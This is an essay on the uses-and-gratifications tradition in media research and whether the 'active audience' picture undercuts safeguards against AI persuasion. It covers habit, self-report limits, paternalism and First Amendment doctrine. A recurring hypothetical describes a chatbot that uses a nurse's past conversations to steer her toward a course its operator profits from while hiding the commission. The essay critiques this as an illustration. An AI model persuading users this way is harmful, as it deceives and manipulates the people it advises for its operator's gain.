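# The Active, Rational Audience and the Case for Protecting Users from AI Persuasion

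## What is the uses-and-gratifications picture of the audience?

Uses and gratifications is a tradition of research on what people do with media and which needs they meet by using it. It goes back to studies of American radio listeners in the 1940s and took its best-known form in the early 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to the internet and mobile phones. They picture media users as people who know roughly what their needs are and choose the newspaper, programme or website that will meet them. A gratification is the satisfaction that a person seeks or gets from using a medium. If this picture is true of people who use AI systems, rules that protect them from persuasion can look needless, or even disrespectful.

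Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she should retrain for other work. The chatbot draws on months of her earlier conversations, which show that she worries about money and that reassurance sways her more than figures do. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on one training course. The chatbot recommends that course, stresses job security, and doesn't mention the commission. If she enrolled and a researcher asked her about it the next day, she would say that she had wanted advice, had gone to the chatbot for it, and was happy with what she got.

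Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether by good means or bad. The chatbot persuaded the nurse using personalisation, which means adapting what a system says or shows to data about one user, or to inferences from that data. It is harder to say whether the chatbot also manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that works around or misuses a person's judgement, though accounts differ on exactly what makes influence manipulative. A gratifications survey would mostly record the nurse's satisfaction, which does not settle the question. How much we can conclude from her satisfaction depends on what the picture of the active user includes, and researchers developed that picture while arguing against an older one.

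### The passive audience and the obstinate one

Livingstone (2005), in *Media Audiences, Interpreters and Users*, describes an older view, long held by both the public and academics, that audiences are ignorant, naïve and defenceless. People seldom thought this of themselves, but they worried about others, especially other people's children. The crudest version compared the media to a hypodermic syringe that injects information into the masses with direct and immediate effect. It rested on the theory of mass society, which held that modern life had cut individuals off from one another and that each of them faced the radio alone.

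It is unclear how many scholars ever believed this. Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, reports that later critics complained that omnipotent media and helpless masses were a straw man, which made the finding that minds are hard to change look like a discovery. Schramm (1960), in *Mass Communications*, had already written that it was never accurate to think of the audience as lonely individuals in direct contact with the media.

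The evidence against the older picture came largely from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University. Between 1940 and about 1960, the Bureau ran a series of panel studies, interviewing the same people several times to learn how Americans decide to vote, buy things, go to the cinema or change an opinion. The researchers found that media campaigns changed fewer minds than advertisers and politicians supposed. One reason was selectivity, meaning that people attend to, take in and remember the messages that suit what they already think. The other was the influence of family and friends, who passed on information and exerted pressure. Elihu Katz, who worked with Lazarsfeld, helped to develop the idea of a "two-step flow", in which messages travel from the media to locally influential people and from them to everyone else. Klapper (1963), in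 *Mass Communication Research*, restated a conclusion that researchers had by then repeated many times, that mass communication is rarely the main influence on people and tends to reinforce the predispositions they already have.

Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought it good for democracy that people could resist the media. However, a voter may be hard to persuade because she never listens to the other party's broadcasts, which does not show that she weighs evidence well. Katz traces selectivity to factors such as age, family history and political affiliation, and resistance based on these keeps out good arguments along with bad ones. Resistance varied between people. According to Macmillan's *Research on Media Effects*, Klapper found in his 1960 book that the media mainly influenced people without strong views on an issue, and had a greater impact on poor and uneducated audiences. The studies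 also dealt only with short campaigns and individual opinions, and in *Media Sociology* Gitlin later made this restriction central to his attack on the whole research programme.

In 1960, Raymond and Alice Bauer reviewed the research on media effects and used it to criticise the theory of mass society. *The Mass Media And The Structure Of American Society* (1960), a reply in the same journal, called the review careful and informative. Raymond Bauer gave the resisting audience its name in "The Obstinate Audience", a paper he read to the Western Psychological Association in April 1963. Klapper, speaking four weeks later, cited it for the idea that communications and audiences affect each other. A broadcaster who wants viewers next week, for example, has to make something they will watch. Bauer's audience therefore resists persuasion and also has some influence over what the persuaders offer.

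In 1959 Katz suggested that researchers ask less about what media do to people and more about what people do with media. Some researchers had already begun to do this in the 1940s. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch, in the 1973–74 article that became the tradition's founding statement, list studies from that decade of quiz programmes, soap operas, serious music on the radio, children's comics and newspapers. Listeners and readers told interviewers they used these to match their wits against others, to get advice for daily life, to give the day a framework, or to feel reassured about the dignity of their role. But the early researchers asked open questions and sorted the answers under labels, mostly without counting how common each answer was. They did not trace the needs to their psychological or social origins or look for connections among the gratifications, so they produced interesting lists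 but no theory.

### The five assumptions

Katz, Jay Blumler and Michael Gurevitch set out to supply the missing framework. Their statement also opens the collection *The Uses of mass communications* (1974), along with a critique by Philip Elliott. They attributed five assumptions to the research of the time, quoted here in their wording as reproduced in Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory*.

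1. The audience is active. By this they meant that "an important part of mass media use" has a goal, and that people's expectations of what certain kinds of content offer shape their patterns of use.
2. The initiative in linking a need to a medium lies with the audience member. They took this to place "a strong limitation on theorizing about any form of straight-line effect" of content on attitudes and behaviour.
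3. The media compete with other sources of satisfaction. Mass communication serves only some human needs, and serves them more or less well. A lonely person can switch on the television or telephone a friend.
4. Researchers can learn many of the goals of media use by asking users. People are "sufficiently self-aware to be able to report their interests and motives", or can at least recognise a motive when an interviewer puts it to them in familiar words.
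5. Researchers should suspend value judgements about the cultural significance of mass communication while they explore the audience's outlook on its own terms.

The assumptions are that an important part of media use is directed at goals and that people can report many of those goals. This leaves room for use without any goal and for goals that nobody can report. The claims about activity, initiative and competition describe people and media, while the rule about value judgements and, in large part, the reliance on self-report are advice on how to conduct a study.

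A survey from the same years shows how the method worked. For *On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things*, Katz, Gurevitch and Haas (1973) collected the needs that the existing literature said the media serve, added some of their own, and cut the list to 35. Interviewers then asked a representative sample of 1,500 Israeli adults how important each need was to them, such as keeping up with the way the government performs its functions. If respondents thought a need at least somewhat important, the interviewers asked how much radio, television, newspapers, books and film each helped them meet it. If a medium did not help, they asked whether it hindered. Finally, they asked whether anything besides the media helped.

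Respondents had no trouble answering, and their answers formed a sensible pattern. They rated books best for knowing oneself and newspapers best for taking part in the life of the country, while friends, family and holidays often served a need better than any medium. Ninety per cent called it very important to feel pride in having a state, and only 16 per cent said the same of escaping everyday reality. The researchers linked these figures to a restrained, some would say puritanical, Israeli attitude to self-indulgence. That may be right, but self-reports cannot show how many respondents wanted to escape and did not care to admit it to an interviewer.

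Similarly, the nurse can report why she turned to the chatbot, and there is no reason to disbelieve her, but she cannot report the commission because she has never heard of it. Self-report is decent evidence of motives and felt satisfaction, but poor evidence of influence the user did not notice.

The suspension of value judgements was aimed at critics of popular culture, who had long used "escapist" as a term of condemnation. Klapper credits Katz and David Foulkes with showing that escape can do people good. Suspending judgement helps researchers find out what a soap opera means to its listeners, but it does not show that the programme is good for anyone. Klapper wanted researchers to go on to study whether it was. Some women, for example, used radio serials as a source of advice on real problems, and Klapper wanted to know whether this made them better or worse at dealing with those problems.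 Some people followed the news to feel informed, more or less regardless of whether the feeling was justified, and Klapper raised the possibility that the feeling stopped them from finding out more.

Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch also left room for such questions. Their programme covers the social and psychological origins of needs, people's expectations of the media, their actual exposure to it, the gratification of their needs, and finally "other consequences, perhaps mostly unintended ones".

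### A formula for what people seek

In the 1980s Philip Palmgreen and J. D. Rayburn made the word "expectations" more precise. They borrowed the expectancy-value model from the psychology of attitudes, where a person's attitude to a thing depends on what they believe about it and how much they care. Applied to media, it reads:

GS = Σ bᵢeᵢ

GS, the gratification sought, is the strength of a person's inclination to turn to some medium, programme or other source. The belief bᵢ is the person's estimate of how likely the source is to have attribute i, and the evaluation eᵢ is how good or bad the person considers that attribute. Σ denotes the sum of the products bᵢeᵢ over all the attributes that the person associates with the source.

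Suppose the nurse is choosing between the chatbot and a careers adviser at the local college, and three attributes matter to her. The scores are invented, and range from 0 to 1 for beliefs and from −3 to +3 for evaluations.

| Attribute | e | b, chatbot | b × e, chatbot | b, adviser | b × e, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers tonight | +2 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fits the advice to her situation | +3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
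| Earns money from her decision | −3 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Total (GS) | | | 4.00 | | 2.00 |

She goes to the chatbot, which is the right choice given what she believes. But the chatbot's operator does in fact earn money from her decision. If she knew this, her belief on the last row would be 1 and the product −3.00, so the chatbot's total would fall to 1.30 and she would see the adviser instead. The formula describes her choice equally well in both cases, because b stands for what she believes, whether or not it is true.

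The same goes for e. Suppose she does learn of the commission, but months of instant replies have made her less patient, so an answer tonight is now worth +3 to her. The chatbot's total is now 2.25 and the adviser's is 2.10, so she goes back to the chatbot. The extra point counts the same whether she thought about her time and decided it was precious or the product trained her to expect speed.

Palmgreen and Rayburn distinguished the gratifications people seek from those they obtain, and what people obtain can change what they believe the next time. Users can therefore learn from disappointment, but how well they learn depends on what they can perceive. The nurse will notice if the chatbot is slow, but an evening of good advice will never correct her belief about the commission. Palmgreen and colleagues asked viewers of television news in 1980 about both the gratifications they sought and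 those they obtained. According to Montgomery College's summary, each gratification sought correlated moderately or strongly with the matching gratification obtained, but viewers did not always report getting what they reported seeking.

### Active, rational, autonomous

The example separates three claims that the phrase "active audience" tends to combine. The first is that users are active, meaning they select and use media for their own purposes. The second is that they are rational, meaning they judge well, with beliefs that fit the evidence and choices that suit their aims. The third is that they are autonomous, meaning they govern their beliefs and choices by values and reasons they accept as their own. The audience assumption is the joint claim that media users are all three.

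A user can have one of these properties and lack another. When the nurse holds the false belief about the commission, she is active and pursues her own ends, but she misjudges the means. When she has acquired the impatience, she may calculate well how to satisfy a preference that she would disown if she saw how it arose. A man who lets a trusted friend choose all his reading is hardly an active reader, but he may have excellent reasons for the arrangement and be fully autonomous in it.

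The founding texts describe audiences as active, with the qualifications already noted, but by 1979 Blumler was listing the nature of the "active" audience among four conceptual issues that the tradition still had to address. Whether people use media so purposefully has been disputed ever since.

The founders attributed only a limited kind of rationality to users. They assumed that users have expectations and act on them, and that users know their own motives well enough to answer a questionnaire. Neither claim implies that the expectations are correct, or that users can tell a sound argument in a broadcast from a bad one. Klapper's listeners, who feel informed whether or not they are, fit all five assumptions.

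The assumptions do not include autonomy. The closest is the claim that the audience member takes the initiative, but this covers only the step from a need to a medium, not where the need came from. Katz and colleagues wrote in the Israeli study that social role and psychological predisposition considerably influence what people select and how they use it, and they found that the importance people gave to various needs differed with education and age. Most needs with a social origin are still a person's own, but the founders treated those origins as a topic for research and did not claim that the resulting needs were people's own. The media may also be among the origins. According to a short account from Aberystwyth University, watching television helps to shape what audiences need and expect.

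Stronger claims came later, some from gratifications researchers themselves. In 1985 two of them, Mark Levy and Sven Windahl, wrote that audience members define the needs and goals behind their own media use. This comes close to asserting autonomy, although they added that activity varies in kind and degree. Teaching materials went further. Montgomery College's chapter says people "consciously choose" the medium that could satisfy their needs, whereas the original assumption was only that they could recognise a motive when someone named it. Textbook slides from McGraw-Hill (2010) say people are self-aware enough to give researchers "an accurate picture" of their media use. The same slides turn the advice about value judgements into the principle that only the audience can assess the value of media content. The original advice was only to set that question aside for the length of a study.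 Under the new principle, the nurse's contentment would settle whether the advice she received was good.

Such changes of wording matter because researchers were drawing policy conclusions from the picture from the start, as Mendelsohn (1974) did in *Behaviorism, Functionalism, and Mass Communications Policy*, a presidential address to American opinion researchers. The most sweeping version, in a reference entry from EBSCO, attributes to Katz the view that people choose the media that suit them best and that the media have no influence on the choice. But in 1973 Katz and colleagues wrote only that audiences adapt what the media offer to their own purposes "more readily than the media overpower them". This comparison leaves open how often the media do overpower people, and whether a medium that adapts itself to each user would overpower people more often than a newspaper does.

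## How well does the picture describe what people do with media?

In October 2012 Jay Blumler, one of the founders of uses and gratifications, gave a seminar on the tradition at Oxford. In its notice for the seminar, the Oxford Internet Institute (2012) asked whether the active audience is "an article of faith or an empirical question", and added that researchers have found gratifications remarkably easy to measure. But measuring gratifications does not show whether audiences are active, because most people asked which of 35 needs a newspaper meets will name a few, whether they chose the paper with care or picked it up because it was lying on the table. To test the claim that audiences are active, researchers first have to say what an inactive user would look like.

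### What would count as an inactive user

In his 1988 literature review "Opposing Conceptions of the Audience", Frank Biocca, a communication researcher at the University of North Carolina, found that researchers used the word "active" in five senses. They could mean that an audience was selective (it chooses among media and programmes), utilitarian (it chooses what serves its needs), intentional (it starts with a purpose), involved (it pays attention and responds), or impervious to influence.

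Biocca objected that these senses together cover almost anything a person can do with a medium. A viewer who picks a documentary is selective. If she leaves the television on all evening for company, she is using it to meet a need. If the programme grips her, she is involved, and if she forgets it by morning, she has resisted its influence. No observation could show that such an audience was inactive, so we learn very little from the claim that it is active.

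An audience can also be active in one sense but not in another. A gripped viewer may be easier to influence than a bored one, so evidence that viewers are involved does not show that they resist influence. Gratifications surveys mostly measure whether media serve people's needs, and people can be very good at finding programmes that do so while believing whatever those programmes tell them.

Mark Levy and Sven Windahl had already proposed a way around the problem in 1984, by treating activity as variable and classifying it by type and timing. The examples below, of someone watching the evening news, are invented.

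| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Chooses one channel's bulletin over another's | Notices the report on hospitals, ignores the sport | Remembers the hospital report |
| Involvement | Looks forward to it | Follows closely, argues with the minister | Keeps thinking about it |
| Utility | Expects to need something to talk about at work | Picks up facts she can use | Brings them up at lunch |

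A viewer can score low in any of the nine cells, so researchers can find out how active she was. This answers Biocca's objection, but it replaces the general claim that the audience is active with findings about how active certain people were, in certain respects and at certain moments. Defenders of the tradition now usually accept this. AURA Lab's *Uses and Gratifications*, a university teaching summary, gives their standard reply, which is that activity is a variable and not a constant. Roger Cooper told a conference in 2010 that everyone is both active and passive to varying degrees, according to Snurb's notes (2010) in *Beyond the Active/Passive Media Dichotomy*, on the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns.

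How critically a person responds also varies from one medium to another. Morley (1992), in *Television audiences and cultural studies*, cites Michael Schudson's remark that very critical readers of fiction may listen uncritically to music at a concert. Similarly, a nurse who checks every drug dose a chatbot gives her may accept its careers advice without checking it. None of the nine cells records whether what the viewer learned was true.

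### Explaining use by needs

Philip Elliott raised two objections to the tradition in his chapter of *The Uses of mass communications*, the volume that made the tradition famous. One is that its explanations are circular. Suppose a researcher finds that a man watches quiz programmes every night and concludes that he needs to test his knowledge. If she then explains the watching by the need, she has only redescribed the watching, because it was her sole evidence for the need.

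A researcher can avoid circularity by measuring the need separately and making a prediction that could fail. The Israeli survey of 1973 partly did this, since interviewers asked how important each need was before asking which media helped with it. The later distinction between gratifications sought and gratifications obtained goes further because, as AURA Lab explains, the gap between the two should predict whether people keep using a channel or abandon it. If viewers with a wide gap stayed and viewers with a narrow gap left, that would count against the theory. The charge of circularity therefore applies to the early lists of needs and to much routine survey work, but not to every possible study. However, respondents who report their needs, satisfaction and viewing in a single interview may still adjust their answers to make them consistent.

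Elliott's other objection was that the approach is too individualistic. It starts from individuals' states of mind, and adding these up does not produce an account of the society that formed them. Morley, who studied how different groups interpreted the BBC programme *Nationwide*, wanted researchers to "break fundamentally" with uses and gratifications for this reason. He argued that people in different classes and subcultures learn different cultural codes, and so understand the same broadcast in systematically different ways. In his view, class limits which interpretations are available to a viewer but does not dictate which one she reaches.

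This is a good objection to treating needs as a complete explanation. If a survey shows that teachers want information and teenagers want company, we still need to know why. The objection is weaker against the claim that people are active, because Morley's viewers were plainly doing something with what they saw.

However, Morley also draws on critics who doubted that active audiences have much power. Ien Ang warned against cheerfully equating "active" with "powerful". Graham Murdock, who studied home computers in the 1980s, pointed out that most users were confined to software whose options someone else had designed. A person playing an adventure game had choices, he wrote, but "they are carefully managed". Gratifications research can describe very well how players choose among the options, but it usually takes the options as given.

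### Use without a fresh decision

The evidence on habit is more damaging to the picture. During television's first three decades, according to *Audience Activity and the Third Generation of Television*, gratifications researchers assumed that audiences were active but had little direct evidence of it. Meanwhile, other researchers could predict a substantial amount of viewing from facts unrelated to viewers' needs. For example, people tended to stay on the same channel for the next programme and to return to channels they already watched. These patterns show that the schedule accounted for behaviour that researchers might otherwise have attributed to motives. They don't prove that viewers were passive, because a broadcaster may well follow a comedy with another comedy that the same people like.

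Robert LaRose, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, offered a psychological mechanism, habit formation. Suppose someone starts checking a news site over breakfast to find out whether a rail strike is going ahead. She does it again on the following days, in the same chair with a cup of coffee. After enough repetitions, the chair and the coffee are enough to make her reach for her phone without considering whether she wants the news, and she keeps checking after the strike ends. In terms of the expectancy-value formula, she weighed what the site offered her when she started, but has not done so since.

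Gratifications researchers had asked about habit but treated it as one more motive. Respondents could agree that they watched television "because it is there" or because it was part of a daily ritual, and the researchers counted these answers as things people seek, like information and entertainment. LaRose interprets such answers as signs that the person has stopped choosing. Gui, Shanahan and Tsay similarly contrast theories of active selection with theories that explain media choice by involuntary processes.

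Researchers have estimated that more than half of media behaviour is habitual. The estimate relies heavily on diary studies that Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy published in 2002, in which students recorded once an hour what they were doing and thinking. The studies counted an activity as habitual if a student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. This test can overcount habit, since a person can watch the same bulletin in the same armchair every night and choose to each time. The true share of media use that involves no decision may be much lower, and it is hard to measure because people are bad at reporting what they do without thinking. Shao (2024) notes that media researchers have paid much less attention to habit than psychologists have.

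Designers can also encourage habits. *The Role of Habit Strength in Social Network Game Play* (2012) found that habit strength was a significant predictor of playing games on social networking sites. Features that required players to repeat the same actions contributed to the habit. A gratifications survey could have correctly found that these players enjoyed the games but missed part of the reason they came back.

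Alan Rubin gave the tradition's best answer in the early 1980s, when he divided television use into two types. Instrumental viewers watch for a purpose and look for particular content, often news or other information. Ritualised viewers turn on the television to relax or pass the time, watch more of it, and care more about the medium than about any one programme. Blumler had conceded in 1979 that many people watch in this second way. Rubin's distinction lets researchers take account of habit while still studying motives, and measure how common each type is. Biocca's objection would apply only if someone counted ritualised viewing as proof of an active audience, and Rubin treated it as the less active kind.

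Habits are not irrational in themselves. A woman who has found a reliable newspaper saves effort by reading it every morning without reconsidering, and she might approve of the habit if asked. LaRose and his colleagues thought that problem use also begins with a favourite activity, which becomes a habit and then gets out of control. So people may approve of their repeated use, regret it or be indifferent to it. A company that sees a million people open its app every day cannot infer that they each decide every day that it is worth opening.

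### Why the dispute keeps returning

Elihu Katz observed in 1980 that researchers had switched about once a decade between seeing the media as powerful and seeing audiences as powerful. Livingstone (1994), in *The rise and fall of audience research*, retold this history and hoped to end the switching. She accepted that people interpret what they watch, but warned that the idea of the active viewer "can be taken too far" when researchers neglect the constraints a programme imposes or treat trivial differences of interpretation as important. She also thought that the old opposition between active and passive audiences had been "finally transcended". Livingstone (2015), in *Active audiences?*, described the debate as far from resolved.

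One reason she gives is that the media keep changing, and each change creates new grounds for dispute. Another is that communication theorists often take audiences for granted as an invisible and indivisible mass, so each generation of audience researchers has to argue again for studying real people. As a result, evidence does not accumulate as it should. A finding about television viewers in 1980 may not hold for people using a website, and theorists who never absorbed the finding will not notice what has changed.

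People who call an audience active or passive are often also saying how far they trust it. Livingstone (2003), in *Media audiences, interpreters, users*, reproduces Richard Butsch's history of American audiences, in which nineteenth-century critics feared active audiences and twentieth-century critics feared passive ones. For the earlier critics, "active" was a complaint, though it later became a compliment. They had rowdy theatre crowds in mind and worried about what such people might do once they had gathered.

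Even the word "audience" has become less definite. Biocca, in *The Breakdown of the "Canonical Audience"*, traced it to physical gatherings such as a theatre crowd or a political rally, and argued that researchers no longer agreed on what it referred to. Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, add that AI-made content undermines the notion of one large, uniform audience. People who disagreed about *Nationwide* had at least watched the same programme, whereas two people who ask a chatbot for advice read different texts that their own questions helped to produce.

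### What people use chatbots for

One might expect chatbot users to fit the active picture better than television viewers do, because a chatbot mostly waits for a request, while a television can run all evening with nobody watching. The largest study of such requests, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), supports this. Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, sampled between May 2024 and June 2025. In 49 per cent of messages the user was asking for information or advice, in 40 per cent the user wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as a draft or code, and in 11 per cent the user was expressing something without seeking either. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while relationships and personal reflection accounted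 for 1.9 per cent of messages.

These are records of behaviour, so they do not depend on people's memories. They show that most messages had an identifiable purpose, but not what led the user to open ChatGPT. A person can open it out of habit and then type a purposeful question. The share of messages of a given kind can also differ from the share of users who send them, so a small minority who confide in a chatbot every night would barely appear in the total.

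Surveys come closer to measuring motives. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media, published *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* in 2025, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that spring. The survey covered AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend or a fictional character. Seventy-two per cent had tried one and 52 per cent used one regularly. The most common reasons were entertainment (30 per cent) and curiosity about the technology (28 per cent). Fewer mentioned advice (18 per cent) or constant availability (17 per cent). Yet a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships. Some may have started out of curiosity and continued for the company, but a single survey cannot show this because it records only the reasons people can think of at one point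 in time.

The reasons people can think of may also be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. The shoppers were sincere, so a survey of their motives would have recorded a preference for better stockings. Self-reports, which the founders trusted, are a safer guide to broad purposes, such as wanting advice, than to why someone took one piece of advice over another.

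Researchers need a standard outside respondents' own answers to assess their judgement. They could check whether the chatbot's advice was correct, and whether users relied on it less when it was wrong. To assess autonomy, they would have to find out how a person's preference arose and whether the person still accepted it after learning this. A teenager who likes his AI companion because it is always available gives the same survey answer regardless of how he came to want that.

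### The three claims against this evidence

People are active in much of their media use, if "active" means choosing media to suit a purpose. This is not true of all use, because habit and the available options explain much of what people do. The claim is strongest for the requests people type into chatbots and weaker for how often they return. Biocca found that "active" was also used to mean impervious to influence, but none of this supports that claim.

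There is less evidence that people are rational. Survey respondents match media to purposes sensibly, and chatbot users mostly ask for things a chatbot can provide, which is some evidence that people choose sources competently. But neither motive surveys nor usage logs measure how well people judge what a source tells them.

The research offers almost no evidence for or against people's autonomy. Elliott and Morley showed that needs have social origins, and LaRose showed that people can keep using media after their original reason for doing so is gone. But a person might reflect on either fact about herself and be content with it, and almost none of these studies had participants reflect in this way.

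## How does the picture become an argument against safeguards?

Opponents of regulation can use the picture of the active user to argue either that such users do not need protection from persuasion or that protecting them is disrespectful. Either argument would count against safeguards, meaning rules, design limits or duties meant to protect users from harmful or manipulative influence. The numbered versions below are reconstructions. People usually make these arguments in fragments, and none of the writers discussed here defends either one in exactly these steps.

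### The efficacy argument

The efficacy argument is about whether unwanted persuasion works.

1. Media users select and interpret messages for purposes of their own.
2. People who do this resist influence that they do not want.
3. A safeguard against persuasion is needed only if people would otherwise give in to influence that they do not want.
4. So safeguards against persuasion are needless.

Evidence that people select messages does not establish the second premise, because selection protects people only from messages they recognise and dislike. The chatbot's sales pitch looks to the nurse like the advice she wanted. Studies of radio listeners in the 1940s cannot establish how much people resist AI systems, but experiments can measure it.

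Even if most people do resist, safeguards could still be worth having. In his 1987 review, Katz listed several kinds of influence that might count as powerful without changing most people's minds. The media might strongly affect a few people, as when some imitate a publicised suicide, or sway the few voters who decide a close election. Similarly, a bank has good reason to block fraudulent emails even if nearly all its customers would delete them.

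The founders of uses and gratifications did not use their findings to argue against regulation. In their Israeli study, which the Ministry of Education and Culture commissioned, Katz and colleagues described gratifications research as ultimately an attempt to understand the media's effects. They noted that studies of television violence mostly found aggressive responses in children already disposed to them, which limits the effect to some children but does not rule it out.

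Jay Blumler later asked for the BBC to have a stricter, more specific duty to inform the public. According to Future of TV, the website of a British inquiry into public service television, he complained that the BBC's purpose of "sustaining citizenship and civil society" was so general that any news editor could claim to serve it. This shows that a founder of the tradition could favour public obligations on the media, although a duty to inform people is different from protecting them against persuasion.

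### What Mendelsohn recommended

Harold Mendelsohn, a communication researcher at the University of Denver, came closer to opposing regulation. He wrote the closing chapter, on policy implications, of *The Uses of Mass Communications*, and he discussed the same subject in his June 1974 presidential address.

In the address, Mendelsohn contrasted two pictures of people. Behaviourists, in his account, think people respond to the media as an engine responds to the accelerator. Functionalists, who study what people use the media for, think people choose a few of the many messages around them and interpret those in light of their own experience. Mendelsohn sided with the functionalists and objected that behaviourist research always leads to censorship. For example, a researcher who believes that violent programmes make viewers violent will want fewer such programmes on the air. He complained that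 behaviourists saw audiences as "incompetent to make meaningful judgments in their own behalf" and therefore wanted "regulatory elitist bodies" to set standards for them.

His own recommendations were modest. He thought research could at best show which audiences the media had neglected, such as preschool children, blue-collar workers and the elderly, and help producers serve them. One of his models was the Children's Television Workshop, which made *Sesame Street*. He welcomed criticism of the media on moral and aesthetic grounds, but objected when critics claimed scientific authority for it. He also called it premature to base large-scale media policy on either school's research, including his own.

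Mendelsohn was wary of appeals to what audiences need. He pointed out that a newspaper can defend its gossip column by citing the public's "need to know", and that a propagandist can claim to meet a need for information. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's operator could say that the chatbot reassures the nurse because she needs reassurance. Mendelsohn also did not accept large audiences as proof that the media were meeting people's needs.

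He also did not think that resistance to the media showed good judgement. Citing the psychologist Carl Hovland, he said that mass communication most influences the brightest and most open-minded people, while the functionally illiterate and the rigidly traditional hardly change. Klapper had found the opposite for uneducated audiences, so researchers disagreed about who resists.

He mainly objected to removing content based on weak experiments. That objection does not apply to a rule that the chatbot must tell the nurse about the commission, because the rule removes no content. But his complaint that regulators treat audiences as incompetent could apply to many kinds of safeguard, and it would still matter if persuasion turned out to be very effective.

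### The respect argument

The respect argument develops this complaint.

1. Users of a medium are competent adults who choose it for purposes of their own.
2. In choosing the medium, they choose the influence that comes with it.
3. A competent adult's choice expresses that person's own judgement about what is good for them.
4. Safeguards limit the influence that users have chosen, and do so for the users' own good.
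5. Limiting what competent adults have chosen, for their own good, overrides their judgement and is paternalistic.
6. It is wrong to treat competent adults paternalistically.
7. So safeguards against persuasion are wrong.

Someone can accept this argument and also believe persuasion works very well. A man may go to a revival meeting because he expects the preacher to move him, and the preacher's success would not give the state a reason to keep the man away.

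The man at the meeting knows what kind of influence he is choosing, but people can choose a medium without choosing each message in it. A woman who subscribes to a newspaper does not choose the advertisement that tomorrow's edition will print in the style of a news report. Similarly, the nurse chose to ask the chatbot for advice, and perhaps she expected it to argue for one option, but she did not know there was a salesman, so she did not choose to hear from one. A defender of the argument might reply that the nurse accepted the risk, since everyone knows companies want to make money. That reply is more reasonable for a customer in a car showroom, where the salesman's interest is obvious, than for someone using a product that presents itself as an adviser and gives no sign of what its operator earns.

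Another weakness of the argument is its assumption that a person's choices express their own judgement, since someone can be active without being autonomous. A gambler may compare several casinos and drive two hours to the one with the best odds, yet wish he had no desire to go. Theories of manipulation differ on how others can exploit such a desire.

Finally, safeguards may not be paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for their own good and without their agreement. A law against false scales protects customers by stopping the grocer from cheating them, and it still lets them decide for themselves what to buy.

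A defender can answer that rules for sellers often restrict buyers too. A ban on making cigarettes binds only manufacturers, but its purpose is to stop people from smoking. In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this "impure" paternalism. He distinguished it from a ban on pollution because smokers, unlike people who breathe dirty air, can choose to avoid the harm. The nurse's case is somewhere between the two. Nothing forced her to enrol in the course, but she could not take into account a commission she had never heard of. A rule against hidden commissions therefore seems closer to a ban on pollution than to a ban on cigarettes.

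Different safeguards leave her with different choices, as these invented examples show.

| Rule for the chatbot's operator | What the nurse can still do | Does the rule override her choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any commission | Take the same advice, knowing who profits | No |
| Do not let commissions affect advice | Get advice, and ask about the same course | Hardly, unless she wanted a sales pitch |
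| Never adapt arguments to a user, even on request | Get advice in a standard form | Yes, if she wanted adapted arguments |
| Do not give career advice | Ask someone else | Yes |

The respect argument is convincing against the last two rules. A smoker who wants to quit might ask a chatbot to use whatever arguments have worked on him before, and a ban on all personalised persuasion would deny him help that he understood and asked for. The argument is also convincing against bans on accurate information that adults seek out. *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), a statement by the American policy group TechFreedom, objects on constitutional grounds to "sweeping prohibitions on AI-provided expert advice". There is also a moral objection, since an adult who wants to know about a drug's side effects has a strong claim to be told. The statement also opposes banning AI companions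 for minors, but the respect argument gives little support there because it starts from the competence of adults.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that a New York bill on chatbots would let the government punish output that officials consider false, or true but harmful, whenever they could point to a supposed injury. If officials punish a true statement because of what the adult who asked for it might do with it, they are substituting their judgement for that adult's.

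### The rational audience in American law

American courts have built much of this thinking into free speech law under the First Amendment. *Nobody's Fools* (Lidsky, 2010) gives the fullest account of what those courts assume about audiences. Lyrissa Lidsky, then a law professor at the University of Florida, was writing about "core speech", which includes at least political speech and, on her broader definition, literary, scientific and artistic speech. She found that the courts assume that audiences can rationally assess the truth, quality and credibility of what they hear, and that more speech is generally better than less. She calls these two assumptions the rational audience model.

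Lidsky borrows from literary theory to explain how judges use the model. Some critics interpret a novel by imagining an educated "implied reader" rather than surveying actual readers. Judges do much the same with disputed speech. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), a man had received a thirty-day sentence for walking through a courthouse in a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. The state court thought the jacket might provoke others to violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that no one likely to be there could reasonably take the slogan as a personal insult. Neither court had much evidence about how people would react, and the two imagined different audiences.

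This model of the audience draws heavily on Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that, if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". His remedy depends on other people hearing the falsehood and being able to answer it. They often can when it appears in a pamphlet or a speech at a rally, but nobody else was present when the chatbot recommended the course to the nurse.

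Courts have sometimes imagined a much more credulous audience for advertising. Commercial speech had no constitutional protection until 1976, when the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Virginia had feared that customers would choose cheap drugs over good service from pharmacists. The Court replied that the state could not protect people by keeping them ignorant. Under a test the Court adopted in 1980, a state may restrict truthful, non-misleading advertising only if the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and goes no further than necessary.

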